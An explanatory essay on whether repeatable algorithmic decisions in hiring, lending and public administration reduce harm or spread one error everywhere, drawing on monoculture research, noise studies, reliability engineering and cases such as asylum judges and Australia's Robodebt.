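# Identical or varied decisions: does repeatability reduce harm or repeat one error everywhere?

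## What makes a decision repeatable, and what is the alternative?

Employers, lenders and public agencies now leave part of their decisions about people to software. For example, a screening program scores a job application, and a cutoff determines whether the applicant is interviewed or rejected. Such programs can give the same answer to the same application every time, which a panel of human readers can't guarantee. This takes luck out of the decision, but it also means that a program that misjudges someone will misjudge that person every time. Some scholars want to reintroduce some chance or keep many different decision-makers. Others reply that this mostly changes who gets the bad luck.

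Suppose an applicant sends the same CV to ten firms and is qualified for all ten jobs. A firm that turns her down makes a false rejection, meaning that it refuses someone it should have accepted. Her chance of getting a job depends on how often each firm makes that mistake and on whether the firms make it independently. If each firm errs for its own reasons, a mistake at one leaves her nine more chances. If a single cause determines all ten decisions, she has in effect applied once, and she is far more likely to end up with no offer.

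Hedden and Raghavan (2026) retell a real case of this sort in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Firm after firm rejected a job-seeker named Kyle Behm. He eventually found out that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected signs of a mental health condition and scored him lower for it. Hedden and Raghavan are sceptical of the danger and think the best-known objections to a shared algorithm fail.

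### The same system and the same input

A decision is deterministic if the same system always produces it from the same input. A stochastic decision depends partly on chance, so the same input can lead to different outcomes.

Determinism in this sense applies only to identical inputs, and only until the vendor updates the program. A deterministic system can still treat two nearly identical applicants differently. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, ran 572 CVs through four AI models seven times each. One of the four, Laya, is a decision model, meaning an AI model that returns probabilities over fixed options instead of writing text. Laya gave each CV the same score every time. But when the researchers added one line at the top of a CV stating a name, gender, ethnicity or origin, nearly every candidate slipped a rank or two, and between 12% and 24% of the shortlisted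 candidates fell out of the top five.

In practice, the input may also stay the same. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play online games and scores the record of their play. The company reuses that record for any further application within 330 days, so someone who fails and applies again a month later is judged on the same data.

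Errors come in two kinds, bias and noise, which everyday speech tends to mix. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview about their 2021 book *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony illustrate both with a family guessing how long a kitchen renovation will take. Everyone guesses too low, and the average shortfall is the bias. The guesses also differ from one another, and that spread is the noise. Sibony insists that noise is *unwanted* variation. Two doctors who give the same patient different diagnoses cannot both be right, but much other disagreement is harmless.

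A deterministic system has no noise, so any error it makes on a case recurs every time it scores that case. Its bias can still be small, because bias is an average. A rule that overrates some people and underrates others may have an average error of zero and still be wrong about the applicant with the ten applications each time it scores her.

What matters for her is whether the errors at different firms go together. Errors are independent if a false rejection at one firm tells you nothing about the next, so that a qualified person whom firm X turned down is no likelier than any other qualified person to fail at firm Y. They are correlated if they fall on the same people more often than that. Suppose three firms each reject half of those who apply. With independent decisions, one applicant in eight should fail at all three. Bommasani and colleagues build their baseline this way. They ask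 how often a single applicant, A, fails at firms X, Y and Z, and compare this with how often three unrelated applicants, B, C and D, would all fail if each applied to one of those firms. An earlier paper, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, makes the comparison a ratio:

$$H = \frac{\text{observed share of people who fail everywhere}}{\text{product of the firms' separate failure rates}}$$

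If decisions are independent, H should be 1. In the three-firm example, H would be 2 if a quarter of applicants failed everywhere instead of an eighth. Real employers can come close to 1. The 2026 study applied its baseline to an earlier experiment with fictitious CVs at 108 large US companies, and the pattern of rejections was indistinguishable from independence.

Systemic rejection means being turned down by every decider one applies to. It is sometimes deserved, so a high ratio of rejections does not necessarily mean a high ratio of mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a would-be lawyer who has not passed the bar exam. If ten firms all reject that person, their decisions are correlated but correct.

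### Repeating a decision and sharing a system

People who praise or fear "consistent" algorithms often have two separate properties in mind. The first is whether one firm's algorithm would give the same result if run twice on the same CV. The second is whether all firms use the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Its opposite, polyculture, is when different decision-makers use different algorithms or judgments. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a monoculture need not be deterministic and a polyculture need not be stochastic, which leaves four combinations.

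| | The ten firms share one system | The ten firms use different systems |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One vendor's fixed model scores the applicant for all ten firms, and she gets the same score ten times | Each firm has its own fixed model, and she gets up to ten different scores, which never change |
| Stochastic | All ten firms use one language model whose shortlists change from run to run | Ten recruiters read her CV, each with personal standards and with good and bad days |

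Pymetrics provides an example of each of the deterministic cells. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 of the vendor's models in use at more than one company. An applicant to two companies that use the same model gets the same score at both, though they might reasonably expect two separate evaluations. Few applicants in the data applied to two such employers. More often, the vendor trained a separate model for each client, using the game records of at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of success and random profiles from its database for contrast. Each of these models is fixed, but they differ from client to client because they are trained on different employees.

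They do not differ completely, however, because twelve of the games are common to all positions and one company built all the models. To cover cases like this, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) widened the definition of monoculture from the same system to *similar* systems, such as those that share training data. The two columns of the table are better read as the ends of a scale.

A system can also be both random and shared. Ul Haq and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose language model, changed its shortlists between runs on identical CVs, with about 30% of its usual top five missing from an average run. If ten firms each ran such a model separately, an applicant would get ten random draws. If a vendor ran it once and sent the result to all ten, she would get only one, and the randomness would not make the firms' errors differ. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of a shared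 algorithm, chance enters once, when the algorithm forms its ranking, and every firm that uses the algorithm receives the same list. Hedden and Raghavan note that some school admissions systems likewise give every school the same randomly generated ranking of pupils, while others draw a new ranking for each school.

### Lotteries, noise and differences between rules

Variation has more than one source, and the sources have little in common apart from the effect.

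A firm can deliberately settle certain cases by lottery, and it knows the odds because it set them. According to Hedden and Raghavan, the philosopher Kathleen Creel favours this for CV screening, with each firm randomising independently. Accidental noise is different because nobody chose it and usually nobody knows how large it is. Kahneman's example is a judge who gives harsher sentences on hot days.

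Decisions can vary between firms without any element of chance if each firm follows its own fixed rule. Suppose an applicant sends her CV to ten firms. One gives most weight to years of experience, another to a particular degree, another to how close she lives. Some will say yes and others no, and if she sends the same CV again, she will get the same answers. The answers may look like luck to her, but someone who knew the ten rules could have predicted them all.

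Hedden and Raghavan point out that when all the algorithms are fixed and the firms hire in a set order, each candidate is either certain to get a job or certain not to, however many different algorithms the firms use. A random hiring order can reintroduce chance, even if the rankings stay fixed. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C, Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B, and each firm has one job. If Firm 1 hires first, it takes A, Firm 2 takes C, and B goes without. If Firm 2 hires first, it takes A, Firm 1 takes B, and C goes without. If the firms shared a ranking, the top two candidates would get the jobs in either order.

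Human hiring mixes these sources of variation. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) list reasons why recruiters at different companies pick different people from the same pile: companies have different needs, managers have different preferences, and prejudice is uneven, with one study attributing 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions to 21% of firms. Some of that variation is noise and some is legitimate. Which it is depends on whether the judgments should have been the same, and this is harder to settle for ten employers than for ten judges. Kahneman says that judges should be interchangeable, and within one court system that seems right. Ten employers filling different vacancies don't have to reach the same decision about an applicant, but they shouldn't reject a qualified one because of something irrelevant, such as the weather.

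### Repeatable and correct

A decision can be repeatable and still be wrong. A rule that rejected everyone whose surname begins with a letter after M would be absurd, even though it would be deterministic and easy to audit.

In a less artificial test, Ul Haq and colleagues had their four models score 1,759 pairs of a CV and a job description, about half of them already labelled as suitable matches. They then measured how well each model's scores separated suitable from unsuitable pairs, on a scale where guessing would get 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Laya, the model that never changed an answer, got 0.520, which is not significantly better than guessing. GPT-6 Luna, the least stable model, got the highest score, 0.647, but its lead over JEV, a nearly deterministic decision model that got 0.632, was small enough to be chance. These results show that a model's stability is no evidence of its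 accuracy, or the reverse. Four models are too few to establish a trade-off between the two, and JEV shows that a model can be about as accurate as its rivals and far steadier.

Repeating a decision across firms is a concern only when the decision is wrong. If all ten firms use the same system and it correctly accepts an applicant, the applicant receives ten acceptances.

### Crops, computers and failing machines

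The word monoculture comes from farming, where it means growing a single crop. The standard cautionary tale is the southern corn leaf blight of 1970. Most of the hybrid corn seed that American farmers planted that year carried the same trait, Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, and a new race of fungus was extremely virulent on corn that had it. The country lost about 16% of its corn crop. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, an article in *Phytopathology*, disputes the textbook account that seed companies blundered by ignoring the danger of uniformity. It argues that the trait made seed production more efficient, the fungus was unusually bad luck, and the epidemic lasted only one year.

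Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied the comparison to computer security in *CyberInsecurity*. They argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate held more than 97% of the market, exposed most of the world's computers to the same attacks at the same time. An identical backup machine protects against a random fault, they reasoned, because the backup probably does not have the same fault. But it offers little protection against an attack that exploits a design flaw, because it has the flaw too, so defending against such an attack requires a different kind of machine.

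Some security experts have also argued for uniformity. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported on a workshop about a US Air Force plan to put virtually the same software on all new desktop computers. The experts backed the plan because they believed that most vulnerabilities came from badly configured machines, and that specialists could get one configuration right, whereas thousands of separate ones would contain mistakes. They recommended protecting against flaws in the shared software itself with artificial diversity, which means making small random changes to each copy of a program that leave its function intact.

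Kleinberg and Raghavan applied the analogy to the screening of job and loan applicants, and argued that a shared algorithm can do harm even without an equivalent of the fungus. Hedden and Raghavan warn against relying on the analogy at all. One reason for caution is that a blighted crop is lost to everyone, while a job that one applicant loses normally goes to another.

A distinction from safety engineering fits the applicant's situation more closely. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, separates random hardware failures from systematic failures. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, give its definition of a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation in the hardware. A systematic failure, according to Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2014), has a deterministic link to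 a certain cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like. A false rejection by a fixed rule is a systematic failure, because sending the CV again will produce the same result until somebody changes the rule. A rejection caused by a recruiter's bad afternoon is closer to a random hardware failure, and a second reader is a sensible remedy.

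*Systematic and random error in systems*, a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list, quotes another note from the standard, which says that engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic ones. Decisions about people are similar. A firm can measure its recruiters' noise by giving several of them the same file and comparing their answers, without knowing which answer is right. A deterministic program run again on the same file gives the same answer, whether right or wrong. To find the program's false rejections, the firm would have to learn how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

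## How does repeating one decision change who is harmed?

If the applicant who is qualified for ten jobs applies for all of them, and each firm wrongly rejects 20% of its qualified applicants, she can expect two false rejections on average. That average is the same whether the firms decide separately or all use one fixed rule, because it doesn't depend on whether their errors coincide. Using one rule does change how the errors are distributed among applicants.

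Suppose qualified applicants each apply to ten firms, and each firm wrongly rejects a fifth of them. If the firms share one fixed rule, all ten reject the same fifth and accept the rest. If the firms err independently, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million. But the chance that none of them rejects her is $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, so 89% of qualified applicants are wrongly rejected at least once.

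| False rejections out of ten | One shared fixed rule | Independent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10.7% |
| One to three | 0% | 77.2% |
| Four to nine | 0% | 12.1% |
| All ten | 20% | 0.00001% |

When a rule is fixed, a "20% error rate" describes the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know whether the rule will accept or reject a particular applicant. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) discusses the same issue for faulty computer programs, whose failures in use are random because nobody knows which inputs will come next.

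The variance of the number of errors measures how unevenly they fall. Let $k$ be the number of firms, $p$ the error rate of each, and $r$ the correlation between the errors of any two firms. Each firm's error, counted as 1 or 0, has variance $p(1-p)$, and each pair of firms has covariance $r\,p(1-p)$. Adding up $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances gives

$$\text{Var}(\text{errors}) = kp(1-p)\,[1+(k-1)r]$$

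With ten firms and a 20% error rate, the variance is 1.6 for independent decisions ($r=0$) and 16 for a shared fixed rule ($r=1$). A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the independent figure, to 3.04. Rejections would be spread more evenly than under independence if exactly two firms rejected each applicant. The variance would then be zero and the correlation would be $-1/9$.

The chance of failing everywhere can rise much faster than the variance, and the variance alone does not determine it. Suppose all ten firms copy a single verdict for one applicant in ten, chosen at random, and judge everyone else independently. The correlation is then only 0.1, but 2% of qualified applicants fail everywhere, nearly 200,000 times as many as under full independence. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for cases where part of each firm's scoring error is common to all the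 firms. If the scoring errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives a share of about 0.8% who fail everywhere. More applications still help when errors are correlated, but less. In their simulation with the pymetrics models, Bommasani and colleagues found that it took 25 applications to guarantee a systemic rejection rate below 0.1%, compared with 10 under independence.

The ratio $H$ of observed to expected systemic rejection also depends heavily on the number of firms. For a fully shared rule with a 20% error rate, $H$ is 25 with three firms and almost two million with ten. $H$ may therefore be higher in one market than in another only because the first market has more firms.

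### When one success is enough, and when one failure is too many

The applicant needs only one job, so independent firms are much safer for her. Now suppose she is a nurse who wants to work abroad and needs ten offices to approve her papers. Each office wrongly refuses 20% of qualified nurses, and one refusal ends the application. Independent offices would stop 89% of qualified nurses, while offices applying the same fixed rule would stop 20%.

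Reliability engineers would call the job search a parallel system, which works as long as one of its components works, and the nurse's application a series system, which needs all of them. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, gives the example of a series system in which a computer needs two microprocessors. If they fail independently, the chance that both survive is the product of their separate chances.

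Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. PTC's *Product Rule*, a page in a reliability-software manual, considers two parts of equal strength under the same load. A load heavy enough to break one will probably break the other, so a series system made of such parts is more reliable than the product rule predicts, and a parallel system is less reliable. If each part works 80% of the time and the two always fail together, both systems work 80% of the time. With independent failures, the series system would work 64% of the time and the parallel one 96%.

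Many hiring processes contain both arrangements. Within a firm, a candidate may have to pass a CV screen, a panel and a final interview in series, but if she is rejected, she can apply to other firms. Arbuzov's model includes an older result by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, who compared organisations in which every screen must approve a project with those in which one approval is enough. The first kind rejects more good projects, and the second accepts more bad ones.

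That second error matters for the ten firms too. Suppose each of them wrongly accepts 20% of *unqualified* applicants. If they decide independently, 89% of unqualified people who apply to all ten will get at least one offer, against 20% under a shared rule. For most jobs this may be a tolerable price, but if the applicants are pilots who are unfit to fly and the firms are airlines, one wrong acceptance can be fatal, and then the shared rule is safer at the same error rate. (These sums also ignore the fixed number of jobs, which means that one person's offer can be another's rejection.)

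Most harms lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose each further rejection hurts more than the last, as it might when someone's savings are running out. If total harm is the square of the number of rejections, the average harm is the variance of that number plus the square of its mean, which is 20 under the shared rule and 5.6 under independence. If the first rejection causes most of the harm, average harm is higher under independence. For example, a first accusation of fraud might ruin a person's reputation, with later ones adding little. If harm is the square root of the number of rejections, the average is 0.63 under the shared rule and 1.30 under independence.

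Among all arrangements that average two errors in ten, the shared fixed rule spreads errors most unevenly, because everyone gets either none or all ten. It is therefore the worst arrangement whenever each additional error does more harm than the last, and the best whenever each does less, whatever the exact curve. If every error does the same harm, the choice of arrangement doesn't change the total.

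### When the same people are hard to judge

The figure of one in ten million assumes that every qualified applicant is equally easy to judge, and real applicants differ. Suppose that one qualified applicant in five has an unusual career that recruiters tend to misread, so that each firm wrongly rejects her 90% of the time. For everyone else the error rate is 2.5%. The average is still 20%, and each firm still makes up its own mind. The share of qualified applicants who fail everywhere is now

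$$0.2 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.8 \times 0.025^{10} \approx 0.07$$

About 7% fail at all ten firms, and almost all of them have unusual careers. This can happen even if the firms share no software, data or staff, as long as they find the same people difficult.

Littlewood and colleagues explain this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 for separately written programs. The model gives each input $x$ a difficulty $\theta(x)$, defined as the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. For any given input, two separately written programs fail independently. But for an input drawn at random, the chance that both fail is

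$$P(\text{both fail}) = (\text{average difficulty})^2 + \text{variance of difficulty}$$

In the hiring example, the chance that two firms both reject a qualified applicant is $0.04 + 0.1225$, or about 16%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. A qualified applicant rejected by one firm has an 81% chance of being rejected by the next, because the first rejection is evidence that she is someone firms tend to misread. The variance would be zero, and the errors fully independent, only if every case were equally difficult.

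In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer takes a majority vote of their outputs. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1985) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 programs written at two universities and a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

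Littlewood and colleagues point out that in the same experiment, groups of three programs deciding by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, so accounts that sometimes treat the experiment as a defeat for diversity go too far. Some groups were still less reliable than some single programs, so the average was no guarantee for any particular group. Among aircraft makers, Airbus used diverse software on its A320, A330 and A340, whereas Boeing decided against it for the 777, partly because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication that helps engineers catch mistakes in the requirements. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the technique again now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, but these versions are not necessarily independent.

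Independent judgment also helps in the hiring example, where it cuts from 20% to 7% the share of qualified applicants whom every firm rejects. Firms could in principle do even better by making their mistakes on different people. Littlewood and colleagues describe an extension of the model in which teams must use different methods, so that inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another. Suppose half of all qualified applicants lack a degree and the other half lack experience. A firm that relies on degrees wrongly rejects 40% of those without a degree and none of those without experience, and a firm that relies on experience does the reverse, so each has an average error rate of 20%. If two firms rely on degrees and decide independently, 8% of all qualified applicants will be rejected by both, but if one firm relies on degrees and the other on experience, they will never reject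 the same qualified person.

Firms that train their own models may still misjudge the same people because the models learned from the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether $k$ models trained on one dataset can all misjudge the same person as rarely as $k$ models trained on separate datasets. If a model from a single training run misjudges a person with probability $q$, then $k$ models trained on independent samples all misjudge that person with probability $q^k$. Whether models trained on shared data can match that rate depends on where the error comes from.

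Sometimes the error comes from the data. Suppose an applicant belongs to a group that makes up one person in a thousand. If ten models are trained on the same random sample of 1,000 people, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes nobody from her group, and all ten may then reject her because they had no example to learn from. Retraining them with new random settings won't add the missing data. Ten separate samples of 1,000 would all miss the group only about once in 22,000 times. A single shared sample of 10,000 would miss it just as rarely, so a larger shared dataset can protect her from this kind of error as effectively as separate datasets, provided one example is enough to learn from.

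In other cases the error comes from the random choices that the training procedure makes, which depend on a starting number called a seed. Fresh seeds can help here even if the data stay the same. Cohen and colleagues prove a bound for procedures whose verdict on a given person rarely changes when the sample changes but the seed does not. If $\rho$ is the chance of such a change, and $q$ is below one half, the chance that all $k$ runs get her wrong is at most

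$$(2q+\sqrt{\rho})^k$$

for at least a share $1-\sqrt{\rho}$ of possible training samples. With $q$ at 5% and $\rho$ at 1%, ten runs would all fail at most about once in ten million times, for at least 90% of samples. The condition on $q$ is essential. If most seeds lead to the wrong answer about her, more seeds mostly produce more wrong answers.

### One fault that hits many people

The errors discussed so far affect one person repeatedly. A shared system can also make errors that affect many people at once, even if each person applies only once.

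Suppose 100 lenders have 10,000 applicants each, and every lending system has a 1% chance per year of a serious fault that harms everyone who applies. If the lenders run separate systems and the faults are independent, one system a year fails on average, harming 10,000 people. If they all share one system, it fails on average once in a hundred years and harms a million people. In both cases, the expected harm is 10,000 people a year and each applicant's risk is 1% a year.

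The yearly number of victims varies much more with the shared system, however. Its standard deviation is about 100,000, compared with about 10,000 for separate systems. With separate systems, at least one lender has a fault in 63% of years, but five or more have one in only about 0.3% of years. The shared system has no fault in 99% of years.

Whether this matters depends on how harm adds up. An applicant rejected by a faulty system can try another lender if lenders use separate systems, but probably cannot if they share one. Courts, regulators and complaint offices may be able to handle 10,000 cases a year but not a million. But people may notice a fault sooner when it affects the whole market, and one repair then fixes it for everyone.

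The comparison also assumes that the shared system is no more reliable than the separate ones. But a vendor that serves 100 lenders can spend more on testing than any one of them could. Security experts backed a uniform Air Force configuration for a similar reason: they expected specialists to get one setup right. If the shared system's yearly fault risk fell to 0.5%, the expected harm would halve. But if society's loss grows with the square of the number of victims, the shared system would need a risk of about 0.02%, one fiftieth of the original, to do as well as the separate systems.

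Nuclear plant operators face this problem with backup equipment, where one defect can disable several components meant to cover for each other. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, says the increased potential for such common-cause failures often adds substantially to the risk from a performance deficiency. Its analysts therefore adjust the probability of a joint failure as well as the probability that the component in question will fail.

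### What averaging can remove

A firm that worries about errors might score each applicant several times and take the mean. The benefit depends on the same correlation as before. If the error in a single score has variance $s^2$, and any two scores have error correlation $r$, the error in the mean of $k$ scores has variance

$$s^2\left[r+\frac{1-r}{k}\right]$$

This is the earlier formula for the number of errors, divided by $k^2$ and with $s^2$ in place of $p(1-p)$. If the errors are independent, ten scores cut the variance to a tenth. If $r$ is above zero, the variance cannot fall below $rs^2$, however many scores the firm adds. Running a deterministic program again on the same CV gives $r=1$, so repetition does not reduce the variance.

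Arbuzov expresses the limit as an effective number of judges, $k/[1+(k-1)r]$, where $k$ is the number of judges and $r$ is the correlation between their biases. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Averaging their scores reduces random day-to-day noise to 29% of one judge's, so the panel's scores become much steadier but stay almost as biased. Even at a correlation of 0.3, an unlimited number of judges would remove bias only as well as 3.3 independent ones. If every judge scores an applicant five points too low, the average will also be five points too low.

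Asking one person twice has a similar limit. Arbuzov cites an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which 428 people each guessed the answers to questions twice. Averaging two guesses made in immediate succession was as accurate as averaging the guesses of 1.11 different people. When the second guess came three weeks later, the figure rose to 1.32. Some of each person's error had changed by then, but much of it remained. Similarly, if a language model's shortlists change from run to run, averaging many runs would steady its assessment of an applicant. The average would still include any error that the model usually makes about her.

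More consistent decisions can be worse for the people whom firms tend to misjudge. In the earlier example, one qualified applicant in five faces a 90% error rate and the others face 2.5%. If one firm replaces its single reader with a majority vote of eleven, each judging independently, the false-rejection rate for the easy cases drops from 2.5% to about one in ten million. For the hard cases it rises from 90% to 99.97%, so an applicant with an unusual career who had one chance in ten of getting through now has about one in 3,400. The firm's overall rate is still 20%, but practically every false rejection now falls on the hard cases.

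## What is gained when every case meets the same rule?

The applicant with ten applications benefits from variation because she can try again, but many people can't. An asylum seeker has one first hearing before one judge, and a defendant has one bail hearing. If either of them gets an unusually harsh judge, their only recourse, at best, is an appeal. In such cases variation between deciders is mostly a danger, and the argument for a single rule is strongest.

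Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein make that argument in *Noise*. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book, quotes their view that noisy judgment is "a source of error as well as injustice". The injustice is that like cases get different treatment. The claim about error rests on a standard result in statistics. If we square the error of each judgment and take the average, then

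$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Each judgment's error is the bias plus that judgment's own deviation from the average. Squaring this sum gives the two squares and a cross term, and the cross term averages to zero because the deviations do.

Suppose several recruiters score the same applicant. On average they score her two points too high, and their scores have a standard deviation of six points, so their average squared error is 2² + 6² = 40. A fixed rule that always gave her the recruiters' average score would keep the bias but remove the variation, reducing the error to 4. But a fixed rule that was seven points off would have an error of 49, which is worse than the recruiters' error. A fixed rule has a smaller error than the recruiters only if its bias is less than about 6.3 points.

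On this measure, a firm that removes noise without changing bias always gains, and it doesn't need to know the right score. A fixed rule removes all the noise, which can come from a recruiter who is consistently harsher than colleagues, harsher only on certain kinds of candidate, or harsher on a bad day.

The formula describes one case at a time, however, and people often apply it to averages over many cases. A fixed rule that overrates half of all applicants by seven points and underrates the other half by seven has an average error of zero, but its average squared error is 49. Over many cases the formula needs another term, for how much the typical error differs from case to case:

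$$\text{average squared error} = (\text{average error})^2 + \text{variance of typical errors between cases} + \text{noise}^2$$

A fixed rule removes only the last term.

More accurate scores can also lead to worse decisions when there is a cutoff. Suppose an applicant deserves 55 points and needs 50 to get an interview. Recruiters give her 48 on average, with a standard deviation of six. If their scores follow a bell curve, she has about a 37% chance of an interview. A rule that always gives her 48 reduces the average squared error from 85 to 49, but she never gets an interview. If the recruiters' average were 52 instead, a rule that always gave her 52 would raise her chance from about 63% to 100%.

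### How much human deciders disagree

Kahneman's interest in noise began with an experiment at an insurance company, which he describes in an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). The experimenters wrote realistic cases in which a financial firm wanted insurance against fraud, and about 50 underwriters each read a case and priced it. The experimenters measured noise as the difference between the premiums of two randomly chosen underwriters, divided by the average of the two. For example, Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* mentions quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by 55% of their average.

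*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports a median difference of 55% between underwriters and 43% between claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. Everyone priced the same file, so differences between customers can't explain the gap. When surveyed, 828 senior executives in various industries expected expert judgments to vary by a median of 10%.

Judges disagree on a similar scale. In a study of criminal sentencing that Next Big Idea Club cites, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

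Outside experiments, two judges seldom decide the same case, so researchers have to compare their records. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, a report from a data research centre, explains that if a court assigns asylum cases at random, each judge who hears enough of them gets an equivalent mix. Differences in how often judges on that court grant asylum therefore can't come from the merits of the cases.

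*Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) examined some 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges. In an extreme example, Colombians who applied in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Women judges granted asylum at a rate 44% higher than men did, and grant rates also varied with a judge's previous career. Applicants' chances also depended on whether they had a lawyer, an inequality that a uniform standard for judges would leave in place.

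These studies measure disagreement, but researchers need to know what happened afterwards to tell whether a fixed rule would do better. Bail cases provide an outcome because released defendants either return to court or don't. To test whether a rule would do better, Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City cases in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) to predict which defendants would fail to appear if released.

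Nobody could observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers relied on differences in leniency among judges who saw similar defendants. They took the people whom lenient judges had released, had the algorithm pick some of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and compared the results. Their policy simulation suggested that the algorithm could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

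Part of that gain could come from better predictions rather than consistency, but the team also built a model that only predicted what the judges would decide, and it did better than the judges. It had learned their habits, including the bad ones, and did better because it left out whatever made judges depart from those habits, which the researchers thought might include mood or the defendant's appearance. This is good evidence that noise alone does harm, although the researchers made the comparison on a computer, not in a courtroom.

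### Why errors on different people do not cancel out

Insurance Thought Leadership reports Kahneman's view that an insurer that quotes one policy too high and another too low has made two mistakes, which do not cancel out. The low quote may win business that loses money, and the high one may drive a customer to a competitor. Total premium income might look right even if the company priced nearly every policy wrongly.

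Suppose the two Miami judges each hear 100 asylum applicants, 50 of whom qualify. The generous judge grants 88 applications, at least 38 of them to people who don't qualify. The harsh judge grants five, turning away at least 45 people who do. Together they grant 93 of 200 applications, close to the correct total of 100, but get at least 83 decisions wrong. The generous judge's mistaken grants don't help the people the harsh judge wrongly sends back to persecution.

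Making the judges agree would not necessarily help. If both granted only 5%, they would turn away at least 90 deserving people, and total errors would rise. If both granted 88%, there would be at least 76 errors, nearly all of the less dangerous kind. The result depends on which standard the uniform rule adopts. Schoenholtz and colleagues decided against quotas for grant rates and instead recommended better training and more effective, independent appeals, which can correct a judge's reasons as well as the numbers.

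### Is a repeated error easier to find?

Supporters of fixed rules also argue that people can find and repair a systematic mistake, whereas noise continues. This argument has some merit. Suppose a firm suspects that its screening program marks down applicants for a two-year career gap. Someone can remove the gap from a CV and run the program again. If the score rises by two points, the gap caused the difference, because nothing else changed.

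Testing human recruiters for the same two-point penalty takes much more work. If their scores have a standard deviation of six points, the firm would need about 70 recruiters to read each version before the difference was even twice its standard error. A bias can be similarly hard to detect in a language model whose answers change from run to run.

A fixed program also lets people rerun old decisions. Researchers have put stored applications back through a vendor's hiring models to see which applicants each model would have failed, and an agency with a faulty rule can do the same to identify everyone it harmed. Correcting the rule once then fixes all future cases, which isn't possible with 225 immigration judges who each have their own habits.

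This requires someone outside the team that built the system to have access to the rule and to the data that went into it. The results must also be broken down by group, because an acceptable overall error rate can hide a very high one for a small group. And whoever finds the fault must be able to stop the system or persuade someone who can.

How long it takes to find and repair an error in a fixed rule can determine whether the rule was worth having. Suppose an agency checks 10,000 claimants a year for fraud, and its staff wrongly accuse 5% of them, or 5,000 people over ten years. A new program wrongly accuses 20% until someone repairs it, and 1% after that. Over the same ten years, it makes 2,900 false accusations if the repair comes after one year and 8,600 if it comes after four. The program makes fewer false accusations than the staff only if someone repairs it within about two years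 and one month.

### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) explains that the scheme divided the tax office's total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. The scheme treated anyone who couldn't explain a discrepancy as owing the government money.

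A woman might earn A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of casual work, then spend 13 fortnights unemployed, claiming benefits and truthfully reporting no income. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. If she had earned the same amount in a steady part-time job, the average would have been correct.

The rule thus failed for people with irregular work, who are common among benefit claimants. The Federal Court of Australia said in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), when approving an earlier settlement, that this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge. Carney (2026) adds in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that government departments already held data that contradicted the assumption of a stable income. Comparing the rule's results for steady and irregular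 earners would have revealed the fault before any letters were sent.

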